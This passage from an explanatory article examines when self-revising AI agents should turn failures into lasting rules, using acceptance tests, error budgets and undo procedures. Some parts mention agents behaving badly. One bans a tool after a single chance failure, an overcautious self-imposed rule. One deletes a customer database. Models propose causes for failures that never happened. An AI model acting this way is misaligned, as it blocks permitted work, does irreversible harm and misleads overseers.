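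An agent can also test for recurrence instead of waiting for it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds "sibling" tasks in which the same error could occur but the details differ. For example, a task to analyze a spreadsheet might become one to query a database, with the same requirement to save the result. The same agent then attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether the error has recurred. The error must appear in at least two of three siblings, and repeats within one sibling count only once.

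Chance errors are more likely to pass this test when there are more attempts per sibling, even though the denominator is known. An error that happens by chance in one attempt out of ten passes about 3 percent of the time with one attempt per sibling, and 18 percent of the time with three.

### Frequent failures and wrong rules

Even a correct count shows only that a failure is frequent. The billing tool's timeouts will keep happening without any special cause, and the count doesn't show how to reduce them.

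*Magnolia* (2026) describes a computational chemistry agent whose users had 103 logged errors and failures in 28 classes, and turned four classes into lasting rules or checklists. They promoted a class when the mistake concerned something the researcher already knew, such as a limit on how long a job could run. They did not use frequency to rank the classes. Of the 24 classes without a rule, 19 recurred at least once, so a threshold of two occurrences would have promoted most of them as well.

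An agent can also draw the same wrong lesson from a failure many times. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that merges similar lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons support each one. A well-supported guideline told the agent to keep fetching pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without the guideline. The researchers had to reword the guideline by hand, and they concluded that support measures "recurrence, not correctness".

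A sensible rule can also have no effect. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules was that agents should stop overestimating how long quick jobs would take. In a replay with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was at least twice the real time in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it. Three runs each way are too few to exclude a small benefit.

The opposite mistake is to credit a rule because the failure stopped. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed tasks that agents had failed and then solved on a later attempt. At the next encounter, agents that had saved a lesson solved 76.9 percent of these tasks again, compared with 52.4 percent for agents without lessons. The lessons seem to have helped, but agents would have solved about half of the tasks again without them.

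Salesforce's *Closing the Loop* treats a review comment that appeared on five code changes in one period and none in the next as something the system has learned to avoid. But a comment that averages two appearances per period would appear at least five times in about 5 percent of periods and not at all in about 14 percent. With enough types of comment, some would drop from five to zero by chance. The number of code changes may also differ between periods.

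*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) does report how many chances errors had to recur. After the developers added rules for nine types of error, none recurred in a combined 74 opportunities. If each type had otherwise recurred 5 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no recurrences would have been about 2 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, it would have been nearly half. The paper presents the result as observational. Showing that a rule works requires comparing the agent with and without it.

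### Has anyone compared thresholds?

The closest measured comparison is by Jayaram and colleagues, who gave agents either all the guidelines or only those that several lessons supported. The table shows the share of 168 AppWorld tasks that each model completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

| Model | No guidelines | Three or more lessons | Two or more lessons | All guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
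| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 83.9% (19) | 85.7% (47) | 89.3% (191) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.8% | 88.4% (29) | not tested | 93.2% (164) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 53.6% (24) | not tested | 51.2% (199) |

Requiring three lessons to support each guideline removed more than half of the benefit for the two stronger models. The researchers treat differences of fewer than five tasks, or about 3 percentage points, as noise. By that standard, the stronger models did better with all their guidelines than with only the well-supported ones, while the difference for gpt-oss-120b is too small to distinguish from noise.

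These results are a serious argument against applying a high threshold to every lesson. Of DeepSeek's 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson, and together they seem to have been useful. Some were probably the result of chance, since repeated runs of the same DeepSeek set-up gave different results on about 32 of the 168 tasks.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence, because a lower threshold also gave the model many more guidelines. A fair test would compare 19 well-supported guidelines with 19 chosen at random. Most of the lessons (228 of DeepSeek's 290) also came from successful runs. The researchers didn't count how many useless or harmful guidelines each threshold let through, and no published experiment appears to have measured that for rules written after chance failures.

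A very low threshold also produces clutter. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi required a rule or an automatic check after any mistake that could plausibly happen again. In six weeks, the rule text grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words, even though a manual clean-up during that time cut it by about a third.

As a compromise, an agent can keep every lesson but apply it to all tasks only after it has recurred. Jayaram and colleagues always included guidelines supported by at least three lessons and added others only when they came from similar tasks. With about 29 guidelines per task, gpt-oss-120b completed 55.4 percent of the tasks. This was its best result, but only slightly better than with the 24 well-supported guidelines alone. The invoice agent could likewise keep a note of its first timeout and look it up the next time the billing tool fails, without banning the tool.

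## How can an agent test a revision before keeping it?

An agent can use an acceptance test to check whether a rule works, comparing its performance with and without the edit before deciding whether to keep it. A recurrence threshold can delay a rule but can't show whether it works.

Most self-revising agents test a revision by running the new version on a small set of tasks and keeping it if it scores higher than the old version.

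### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose the invoice agent has 40 test invoices and proposes an edit that makes no difference, so both versions succeed 90 percent of the time. If each version runs once on all 40 invoices, the new one scores higher about 42 percent of the time by chance. An agent that proposes 20 useless edits would keep about eight of them.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches significance. A conventional test lets a useless edit pass 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 useless edits passes is 64 percent. Careful researchers therefore correct for the number of tests. The simple rule makes no such correction, and it lets a useless edit pass 42 percent of the time. This helps explain why nearly all of MemPro's accepted revisions had gains within the noise.

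Testing every revision on the same 40 invoices also risks overfitting, which *AgentEvolver* (2026) warns about. A model that reads the failures on those invoices will write edits to suit them, so the score can rise while the agent gets no better at other invoices. A test result is no longer independent evidence once somebody has used it to write another revision. The paper recommends freezing the candidate before its final evaluation and using separate acceptance tests.

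A larger test set helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. Testing each edit on new tasks would be better. ZayxShawn objects that agents rarely have a steady supply of tasks with known answers. An invoice agent might have one, since new invoices arrive every day and the billing company's records show which ones went out.

### A betting score

PACE replaces the simple rule with a running score:

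1. Run the old and new versions on the same task.
2. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the result.
3. Start the score at 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does.
4. Accept the edit as soon as the score reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

The score works like money in a betting game. You start with one dollar and stake half of what you have on the new version each time the results differ. If the edit is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average outcome of a bet is

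0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1,

so you neither gain nor lose on average. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays at 1 on average can reach 20 at most one time in 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds even if you look at the score after every task. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if you keep checking and stop when the result looks good.

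Eight straight wins are enough, because they bring the score to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so an edit with one loss needs ten wins, and an edit with three losses needs thirteen.

An edit has to win more than about 63 percent of the untied pairs for the score to grow in the long run, because at that rate the gains and losses cancel out (1.5^0.63 × 0.5^0.37 ≈ 1). Below that, the score tends to shrink, and the edit passes only with a lucky streak early on. The table gives the chance of passing within 20 untied pairs.

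| Share of untied pairs the edit wins | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 2% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 97% |

Small real gains therefore usually fail the test. Suppose an edit cuts the invoice agent's failure rate from 10 to 7 percent, and all failures are independent. The edit wins about 60 percent of the untied pairs and has less than an even chance of passing, however many invoices you run. Multiplying by 1.2 for a win and 0.8 for a loss instead would lower the break-even point to 55 percent, but even an edit that won every untied pair would then need 17 of them to pass.

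Large differences are much easier to detect. Retrying after a timeout, which cuts failures from 10 to 1 percent, wins about 92 percent of untied pairs and would typically pass after ten of them, or around 90 invoices. A revision that bans the billing tool in favor of a web form with a 20 percent failure rate would pass less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent under the simple rule with 40 invoices.

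### Results on small models

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, which solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The loop used the same 40 test problems every round. ZayxShawn used a separate set of 120 problems, which did not influence the decisions to accept edits, to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

In one experiment, the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available. The table gives averages over three runs.

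| Model size (parameters) | Edits kept by simple rule | Edits kept by PACE | Accuracy change, simple rule | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

Between 72 and 100 percent of the edits that the simple rule kept did not improve performance on the separate problems. Most of the harm was to the smallest model. The middle model's 3-point drop varied too much between runs to mean much, and the largest model made 13 pointless changes to its prompt without getting worse.

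In the other main experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large gain. PACE kept the edit that removed the instruction in every run, and kept no others. The simple rule also kept that edit, but it kept about two others per run. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it would gain about 18 points, the simple rule gained all 18 on average and PACE gained 14, though 17 percent of the simple rule's edits were harmful.

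A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both main experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring solid evidence rather than from the betting score. But with the betting score, you can stop early and don't have to choose the number of tasks beforehand. In the planted experiment, PACE used about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

### An error budget for the whole run

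PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately and assumes that a useless edit is equally likely to win or lose. An agent that tests 100 useless edits may still keep up to five of them on average.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a way to limit the chance that an agent accepts any unhelpful edit during an entire run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The statistical version requires strong evidence instead of a proof. It starts with an error budget, for example 5 percent, and each confirmation test uses up part of it. As long as each test is valid and the parts add up to no more than 5 percent, the chance of ever accepting an unhelpful edit is also no more than 5 percent.

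An agent doesn't need to know in advance how many edits it will test, because an endless series of shrinking amounts can have a finite sum. One such schedule gives test number k an error level of

0.05 / (1.645 × k²).

With PACE's betting score, the first edit would then need nine straight wins, the tenth 20 and the hundredth 32. Later edits need more wins, but the number rises slowly. The larger drawback is that small improvements become even harder to accept.

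The paper's evidence comes mainly from numerical and synthetic experiments. The paper also includes a demonstration of the method accepting edits, but it was too short to check the error rate over a long run.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, from JPMorgan Chase, builds on this method. After each round, the system records its decision and how much of the error budget it has used, so people can audit the run later. In single runs on 52 software problems, the full system solved four more problems with one model and five more with another. But the developers left the test for harness edits out of those runs because it took too long, so the results don't show whether that test helps.

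### Choosing among several candidates

Some agents write several edits at once and keep the one that scores best, which makes chance gains larger. If the invoice agent tested eight useless edits on 40 invoices each, the best score would be about 96 percent, even though all eight edits have a true success rate of 90 percent.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes BranchCert, which makes one decision for the whole batch. It runs the candidates and the current version on the same tasks in random order. After each result, it calculates how large each candidate's total gain could still plausibly be. It stops when one candidate has met the required improvement, when none can, or when the budget runs out. All the comparisons share the current version's results, so the agent needs to collect those only once. The error levels for successive rounds can follow the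 shrinking schedule described above.

The researchers tested BranchCert on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that rewrote its own prompt. Each round had eight candidate prompts. To pass, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems without losing more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. BranchCert reached the right verdict in all 384 replays of 48 rounds, using an average of 19.4 percent of the possible results. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the right verdict was that no candidate passed.

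A common shortcut did far worse. It accepts the first candidate that beats the current version on a handful of tasks without losing to it on a few control tasks. It accepted a candidate that missed the requirement in 58 percent of replays with three tasks of each kind, 79 percent with ten and 77 percent with 30. More tasks probably failed to help because they made exact ties less common, so small chance gains passed the test more often.

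Each method ran its own loop three times with the same budget. The BranchCert loop gained 11.2 points on new mathematics problems. The shortcut lost 0.8 points after accepting 22 edits, 18 of which did not meet the requirement. Testing every candidate on every task gained only 5.3 points, because the budget allowed four rounds instead of twelve.

BranchCert's guarantee applies to the recorded results, and each version runs only once on each task, so the guarantee doesn't correct for a candidate's luck in those runs. About 6 percent of results changed when the researchers reran one round. With 1,500 tasks, that much variation would give the difference between two versions' scores a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, so luck matters little. With 40 tasks, the standard deviation would be almost 4 points.

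### Gains on failed tasks, losses on solved ones

An edit can raise the average by fixing some tasks and breaking others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that examines the two effects separately. Let Z be the current failure rate and L the contribution of failed tasks to the overall success rate, that is, Z times the average gain on those tasks. Let D be the average size of the change on tasks the agent used to solve, counting gains and losses alike. Then

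overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The rule accepts an edit if L is large enough and D small enough to keep the right-hand side above zero, after allowing for measurement error.

Suppose 10 percent of invoices always fail because the billing tool can't read their addresses. An edit that fixes 60 percent of these has L = 6 points. If the rule caps D at 5 points, the edit can lose at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points on the other invoices, so its net gain is at least 1.5 points.

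This creates a ceiling, because a good agent has few failures left to fix. With the same 5-point allowance, no revision can pass if the agent fails fewer than about 4.8 percent of its tasks, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which subtracts only the measured losses rather than the largest allowed change. Improvements above the ceiling can pass this rule, but smaller gains need more evidence. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining gap to perfect performance. In the test design they analyze, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly in proportion to 1/u², so the total number of runs grows even faster.

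Neither rule works well when failures are purely due to chance. If every invoice has the same 10 percent chance of a timeout, each counts partly as a failed task and partly as a solved one. Retrying raises the success rate of each by 9 points, so L is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points, while D is 9 points. Under the first rule, the agent would reject the retry because the 9-point improvement on "solved" invoices counts as a possible loss. Under the second, it could accept the retry, but with a guaranteed gain of only 0.9 points. Comparing overall success rates directly, as in PACE, works better here.

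Cai and colleagues also tested how often a rule of the first kind misses real improvements. Models wrote 288 harness revisions for an agent that solves data-science problems. Using 48 validation tasks for each group of revisions, the rule passed only two. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that about a third met the target for both gains and changes. Some of those probably met it by chance, but further runs confirmed that one rejected revision had gained at least 5.6 points on those tasks.

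### Does a lesson hold outside its source case?

A lesson may work on the task that produced it and cause trouble elsewhere. The invoice agent might learn to use the web form for customers with long addresses, then use it for overseas customers, whose tax numbers the form doesn't accept. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test for this by requiring every lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check it. The system then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks:

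- eight where it should help
- 16 chosen to expose overgeneralization, such as cases that look similar but don't meet the lesson's conditions
- 16 that the agent already solves.

By default, a lesson must raise the score on the first set by at least 3 points, fail on no more than 5 percent of the second, and lower the score on the third by no more than 1 point. If the lesson helps but fails in some identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tries again.

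In one analysis, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that a test of improvement alone would have kept. These had helped enough on the first set but failed on 23 percent of the tasks meant to expose overgeneralization. Removing the overgeneralization tasks raised the share of kept lessons that were harmful from 3.6 to 10.6 percent and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8 to 37.4 percent.

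The sets are small, though. With 16 tasks, the 5 percent limit allows no failures, because one failure is already 6 percent. Even a clean result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17 percent. A harmless lesson can also fail the test by chance. If each task ran once and failed 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, the lesson would pass all 16 only 19 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues allow for repeated runs, which this kind of test needs wherever results vary by chance.

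### Release rules

Other researchers borrow their rules from software development, where teams test each new version before releasing it. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that writes one new version at a time and compares it with the current one task by task. The system counts how many failed tasks now pass and how many passed tasks now fail, and gives more weight to the new failures.

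On a benchmark of tool use, the third version fixed 42 tasks and broke 28. The simple rule would have kept it for its net gain of 14, but AgentDevel rejected it. The first version, which fixed 38 and broke 4, passed. In a separate comparison on WebArena, removing this check raised the number of broken tasks from 18 to 95 and the final score on new tasks from 34.2 to 35.0 percent. The check therefore made the agent's behavior steadier without improving its average score, which may still suit a company whose customers rely on what already works.

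Zhang sets no universal limit on broken tasks and doesn't report how many tasks would change outcome if the same version ran twice. That number matters because chance alone can change many outcomes. If the unchanged invoice agent ran twice on 1,000 invoices, about 90 would go from success to failure and about 90 from failure to success.

AskALCF, the support assistant at Argonne, has a more careful procedure for revising its diagnostic system. Before testing an edit, its developers list the cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. This prevents anyone from searching the results afterward for a group that happened to improve. They also test a null edit, which changes the wording but not the meaning. Jiang and colleagues found that the null edit changed 9 of 171 results in one trial and 11 in another, with only two results changing in both. If an edit changes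 about ten results, those changes may therefore be due to chance.

Three of the twelve real edits passed. Together they raised agreement with human experts from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. On the 52 cases that were not used to write or choose the edits, agreement rose from 35 to 40. This is encouraging, but 52 cases is a small number to rely on.

### Measuring the new version again

After accepting an edit, an agent should measure the new version again before testing the next one. The score that got the edit accepted is probably too high, because lucky scores are more likely to pass. If the invoice agent recorded 96 percent for a version whose true success rate is 90 percent, a later edit that raised the true rate to 95 percent would look like a decline.

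Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a limit for this inflation. If an agent picks the best of K candidates and each score has noise of size s, the winner's score is too high on average by at most

s × √(2 ln K).

On their travel-planning benchmark, the score from one run of the 48 development tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06 for single runs and half that for averages of four runs. The researchers averaged four runs for every score and remeasured the new version after each accepted edit.

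Their acceptance rule was otherwise loose. It rejected an edit only if the average score fell by more than 0.02 or some measures of the agent's behavior got clearly worse. A useless edit would pass the score check about 89 percent of the time. Even so, the smaller of their two main models improved from 0.16 to 0.29 on the development tasks, and its gain on 72 other tasks was nearly as large. A strict test matters less when the starting harness is poor and many of the proposed edits are good. Once an agent has little left to improve, the same rule would accept many useless edits.

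### Undoing an edit

No acceptance test catches every bad edit, so the agent needs a way to return to an earlier version. This is harder than deleting the new text. If an edit changed a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the old value can be restored only if somebody saved it. If there was no time limit before, undoing the edit means removing the setting.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write edits for 600 simulated harness tasks, along with a procedure for undoing each edit. Of the 478 edits that improved the harness, 197 (41 percent) had an undo procedure that failed the researchers' checks. The model could repair most of these procedures once it had a richer set of undo commands.

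In the same paper, saving a copy of the affected parts worked better than EvoUndo. When other changes had affected different parts of the harness, saved copies restored the right state in all 300 cases, and EvoUndo did in 243. When the changes had affected the same part, saved copies worked in 159 of 300 cases and EvoUndo in 131. An agent should therefore save a copy before every edit, but removing an old edit can still be difficult once later ones depend on it.

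Sah and colleagues did not model outside services. Restoring the invoice agent's old instructions won't withdraw invoices that it has already sent.

The agent also needs a rule for when to undo a revision. Reverting after the next failure would repeat the original mistake, since that failure may also be due to chance. The agent can check results against the old control limits, and it can test removing a rule the same way it tests adding one.

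### What a test costs and what it leaves out

Testing a revision reliably takes many runs. Suppose an edit cuts the invoice agent's failure rate from 10 to 5 percent. PACE would need about 430 invoices on average to accept the edit, with both versions processing each one. BranchCert used only 19.4 percent of the possible results, but that still meant about 5,200 runs per round. For an agent that sends 20 invoices a week, testing most small edits would take more effort than the edits are worth, and leaving the instructions alone may be the better choice.

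An agent can start with quick checks that remove some bad edits. *Small but Mighty* (2026) uses automatically generated software tests to check whether a change to an agent's code alters what the code does. These tests rejected 60 percent of the edits that altered its behavior, while the project's own tests rejected 25 percent. The generated tests also rejected 4 percent of the edits that didn't alter its behavior. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and used no language model. This kind of check suits edits meant only to make the code faster or tidier, but it can't show whether a deliberate change in behavior is an improvement.

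An agent can also use fewer runs by choosing test tasks that the edit should affect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, start with at least five such tasks, include some that might reveal damage, and confirm any improvement on a mostly new batch. They allowed 200 runs and model sessions in total, while a competing method could use up to 4,800 runs. Their agents did better on new tasks than the competing methods' agents.

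This should work well for faults tied to particular tasks. For chance timeouts, no invoice is more relevant than another, and small batches reveal little. If an edit had to score higher on two batches of five invoices, a useless edit would pass about 7 percent of the time and the very effective retry only about 15 percent. Xu and colleagues also examine how the agent behaved in each run, which might show that an invoice succeeded only because of a retry.

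Even a large test can miss harm to cases it doesn't contain. If 2 percent of invoices go overseas and an edit breaks all of them, a random set of 40 test invoices has a 45 percent chance of including none. Deliberately adding some overseas invoices would fix this, if somebody thinks to do it. The test also has to count duplicate invoices as well as failed ones, or the agent may keep a retry that creates duplicates.

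## When should an agent react to a single failure?

Control charts, recurrence thresholds and acceptance tests all make an agent wait for more evidence before it revises itself. Waiting can be the wrong choice when the cause of a failure is clear the first time, or when the failure is so damaging that the agent shouldn't risk a second one.

### What one trace can show

Suppose the billing company renames a field in its system from "customer_id" to "client_id", and the invoice agent's next call returns the error "unknown field: customer_id". If nothing had changed, a correct request would get this error perhaps once in 100,000 calls. After a rename, every request gets it. As with replays, one such error therefore multiplies the odds of a rename by 100,000. Even if the chance that someone had renamed the field since the last successful call was only 1 in 10,000 before the error, the odds of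 a rename are now 10 to 1. A timeout multiplies the odds of a fault by ten at most, but a control chart would count each of these errors as one failure.

The factor of 100,000 assumes that the agent sent the right field name. If it misspells a name once in every 1,000 calls, the factor is only 1,000, and the odds are still 10 to 1 against a rename. The trace includes the request, so it usually shows whether the agent misspelled the name. The agent can also look up the current documentation or send a test request with the new name, which takes seconds and doesn't depend on a model's diagnosis.

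A trace can show what stopped a run without showing what to do about it. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) separate the immediate cause of a failure from the recent decisions that allowed it and from the root cause. They point out that a run that fails at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3. "Permission denied" is an immediate cause. An administrator may have removed the invoice agent's permission by mistake, or on purpose because a contract had ended. Asking the administrator is right in either case, but switching to the web form would be wrong if the permission was removed on purpose.

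### Other reasons not to wait

When an interface has changed for good, every further call will fail, so an agent that waits for more failures won't wait long. With a recurrence threshold of three, the invoice agent would lose two more invoices before reacting to the renamed field. That loss is small if a failed invoice costs a few dollars to resend, but large if each failure leaves a hospital without a delivery.

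A stronger objection is that some agents do tasks too rarely to collect enough data quickly. An agent that runs a monthly payroll would need more than a year and a half to collect 20 results, the usual minimum for a control chart. Mohammed recommends a simpler run chart when there is too little data for control limits. It plots each result, such as the time the payroll took, around the median. Six results in a row on the same side count as unusual, since a stable process puts six given results above the median only 1.6 percent of the time. Over 20 results, however, a stable process has about a 24 percent chance of producing such a run on one side or the other, if the median is known. The rule also needs at least six months of payrolls to give a signal.

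So the payroll agent may have to decide with little data, but that doesn't make a single failure more informative. The agent can sometimes get more evidence by replaying the payroll on a test copy or by using records from other agents that call the same tools.

The case against waiting for more failures is strongest when a single failure has severe consequences. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, for example, a rule that requires three such failures before any change would be unacceptable.

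### Four responses to a failure

"Reacting" to a failure can mean four different things, which need different amounts of evidence:

| Response | Failed invoice | Deleted database | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Pause sending if failures continue | Withdraw permission to delete | A credible risk of further harm |
| Repair the case | Check whether the invoice went out, then resend it | Restore a backup | What happened in this case |
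| Record the incident | Log the timeout and the number of calls | Save the commands and logs | None |
| Change the standing procedure | Add an automatic retry | Require approval for deletions | That the harm is likely to recur and the change would reduce it |

An agent can make the first three responses after every serious failure without tampering. Only the last normally needs statistical evidence, and direct evidence can be enough when the cause is as clear as a renamed field.

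Containing the harm and recording the incident can both turn into a lasting change in the agent's behavior. Pausing the invoice agent's use of the billing tool for an hour contains the harm from an outage, but a pause with no end time becomes a ban. Similarly, a log written for investigators can change what the agent does if the agent reads it before each task. The models in *Lessons from Luck* changed tools because of a saved note about one failure, even though no one had edited their instructions. A containment measure therefore needs an end time, and the incident record should be separate from the agent's working memory.

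### Comparing the costs

To decide whether to change the procedure at once, you can compare the expected cost of waiting with the expected cost of a false revision. Let

- p be the probability that the failure has a lasting cause that the edit would remove
- W be the expected cost of further failures while you wait for evidence, if there is such a cause
- F be the expected cost of the edit, if there isn't.

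Revising at once is better when

p × W > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as

p > F / (F + W).

W covers only the waiting period, because you can still make the edit afterward. F covers the whole time until somebody removes the edit, so it is especially large for a rule that tends to stay, like the ban on the billing tool.

Suppose an invoice shows an amount as "1200" instead of "1,200.00", and correcting it costs $2. If the agent waits until the error has happened twice more, W is $4. The proposed edit adds a formatting rule. Suppose a useless rule would raise the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points over the next 1,000 invoices, as in the earlier example, and each failure costs $20. Then F is $10, so the agent should revise at once only if p is above 71 percent. If the model probably chose the odd format by chance and p is 20 percent, waiting costs $0.80 on average and revising costs $8.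 If the agent instead finds the wrong format in the invoice template, p is close to 100 percent and it should fix the template immediately.

Now suppose the agent has deleted the customer database, at a cost of $200,000. If the deletion had a lasting cause, there is a 50 percent chance of a second deletion before anyone finds that cause, so W is $100,000. One edit is to require a person's approval for every deletion. With 500 deletions a year and $4 of someone's time for each, F is $2,000 over a year. Another edit is to ban the agent from the database, which prevents much of its useful work and costs $150,000.

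| Proposed edit | W | F | Revise at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra formatting rule | $4 | $10 | 71% |
| Approval for deletions | $100,000 | $2,000 | 2% |
| Ban on database access | $100,000 | $150,000 | 60% |

The severity of the failure justifies a cheap precaution on very weak evidence, but it doesn't justify every edit that someone proposes in response.

Approval may be worthwhile even if the deletion was pure chance, because a model that picks the wrong database at random will eventually do so again. If the approver catches every wrong deletion, the $2,000 is well spent as long as more than one deletion command in 50,000 would go wrong. Requiring approval makes the whole process safer instead of compensating for the latest result, so it isn't tampering. Someone could have done the same calculation the day before the incident.

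Much of the benefit of acting at once comes from containing the harm. Suppose that suspending the agent's permission to delete for a week costs $500 and prevents a second deletion in that time. W for that week falls from $100,000 to $500, and banning the agent from the database before the investigation ends would be justified only if p were above 99.7 percent.

The weakest part of the rule is p. Models sometimes propose causes for failures that never happened, as the board-game experiment found, so the model proposing the edit shouldn't be the only one to estimate p. The estimate of W also matters. If an agent may decide that the next failure could cost $10 million, almost any edit will pass, so a person should set the cost of severe failures beforehand.

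### Systems that improved by revising after failures

Several systems have measurably improved by revising themselves after failures, which seems to be evidence against waiting. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the systems kept each revision or selected among many.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each step, a model reads the log of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement. The agent implements the improvement, and the new version attempts a set of coding tasks. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, including versions that score worse than their parents. It then picks versions to revise, favoring those with high scores and few working descendants.

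After 80 steps, the best version solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that had no archive and always revised its latest working version, whatever its score. This system resembles an agent that reacts to one failure after another and keeps nearly all its edits. It solved only 23.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it began and ended at 14.0 percent, while the full system reached 38.0 percent. Both systems used failed tasks to decide what to change, so most of the gain seems to have come from choosing which versions to build on.

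Selection also made the result look better than it was. The 38.0 percent on Polyglot comes from the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark, the same version scored 30.7 percent, still more than twice the starting score of 14.2 percent. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its success there did not depend on one lucky search. The researchers give only one score for the system without the archive. Some gains depended on the model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the version developed on Polyglot, they scored only 1.3 and 1.2 points higher than with the original agent.

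An agent can improve even when most of its proposed edits are harmful, if it keeps only the ones that help. Suppose one edit in ten raises the success rate by 5 points and the other nine each lower it by 1. Over 20 such edits, an agent that keeps them all loses 8 points on average, while one that keeps only the good edits gains 10.

GEPA, the prompt-revising method mentioned earlier, is another system of this kind. It runs three random training tasks at a time and gives a model the traces and feedback (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025). The model rewrites a prompt, and GEPA discards the new version unless it scores higher on the same three tasks. This first filter is weak, because if every task succeeds half the time whatever the prompt, a useless edit passes 34 percent of the time. But GEPA then tests each surviving prompt on a larger validation set, usually of a few hundred tasks,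 and returns the one with the best average. It uses most of its runs for this validation rather than for learning from failures.

On test tasks that played no part in the search, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 percent for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, later ran the method three times on each of several benchmarks. This gives a rough idea of which of the original gains could be luck:

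| Benchmark and model | Original gain (points) | Standard deviation between later runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| HoVer, GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The largest gains are far too big to be chance, but the smallest could easily be noise. The later HotpotQA scores were about 10 points lower than the original scores, though the set-ups differed.

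Zhao and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion when they tested different ways of merging two revised prompts. Three of their 90 combinations of model, benchmark and merging method scored at least 20 points below GEPA without merging. When they repeated some of these with new random choices, the scores came within a few points of the version without merging. Ruling out those methods after one bad run would have been the same mistake the invoice agent made.

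Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ESPO* that GEPA would do better if it looked at more failures before each revision, because a model that sees only a few random errors at a time keeps adding redundant rules. Their method first sorts all the errors on 70 training examples into three to seven patterns. It then writes several kinds of revision, including some that remove rules, and picks the prompt that wins most often when the validation examples are resampled. Starting from deliberately bad prompts, it reached an average accuracy of 74.7 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.9 percent for GEPA, and its prompts were about half as long. The sorting step alone added 2.0 points. Writing more varied revisions without the more careful selection lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so the extra revisions helped only with a reliable way to choose among them.

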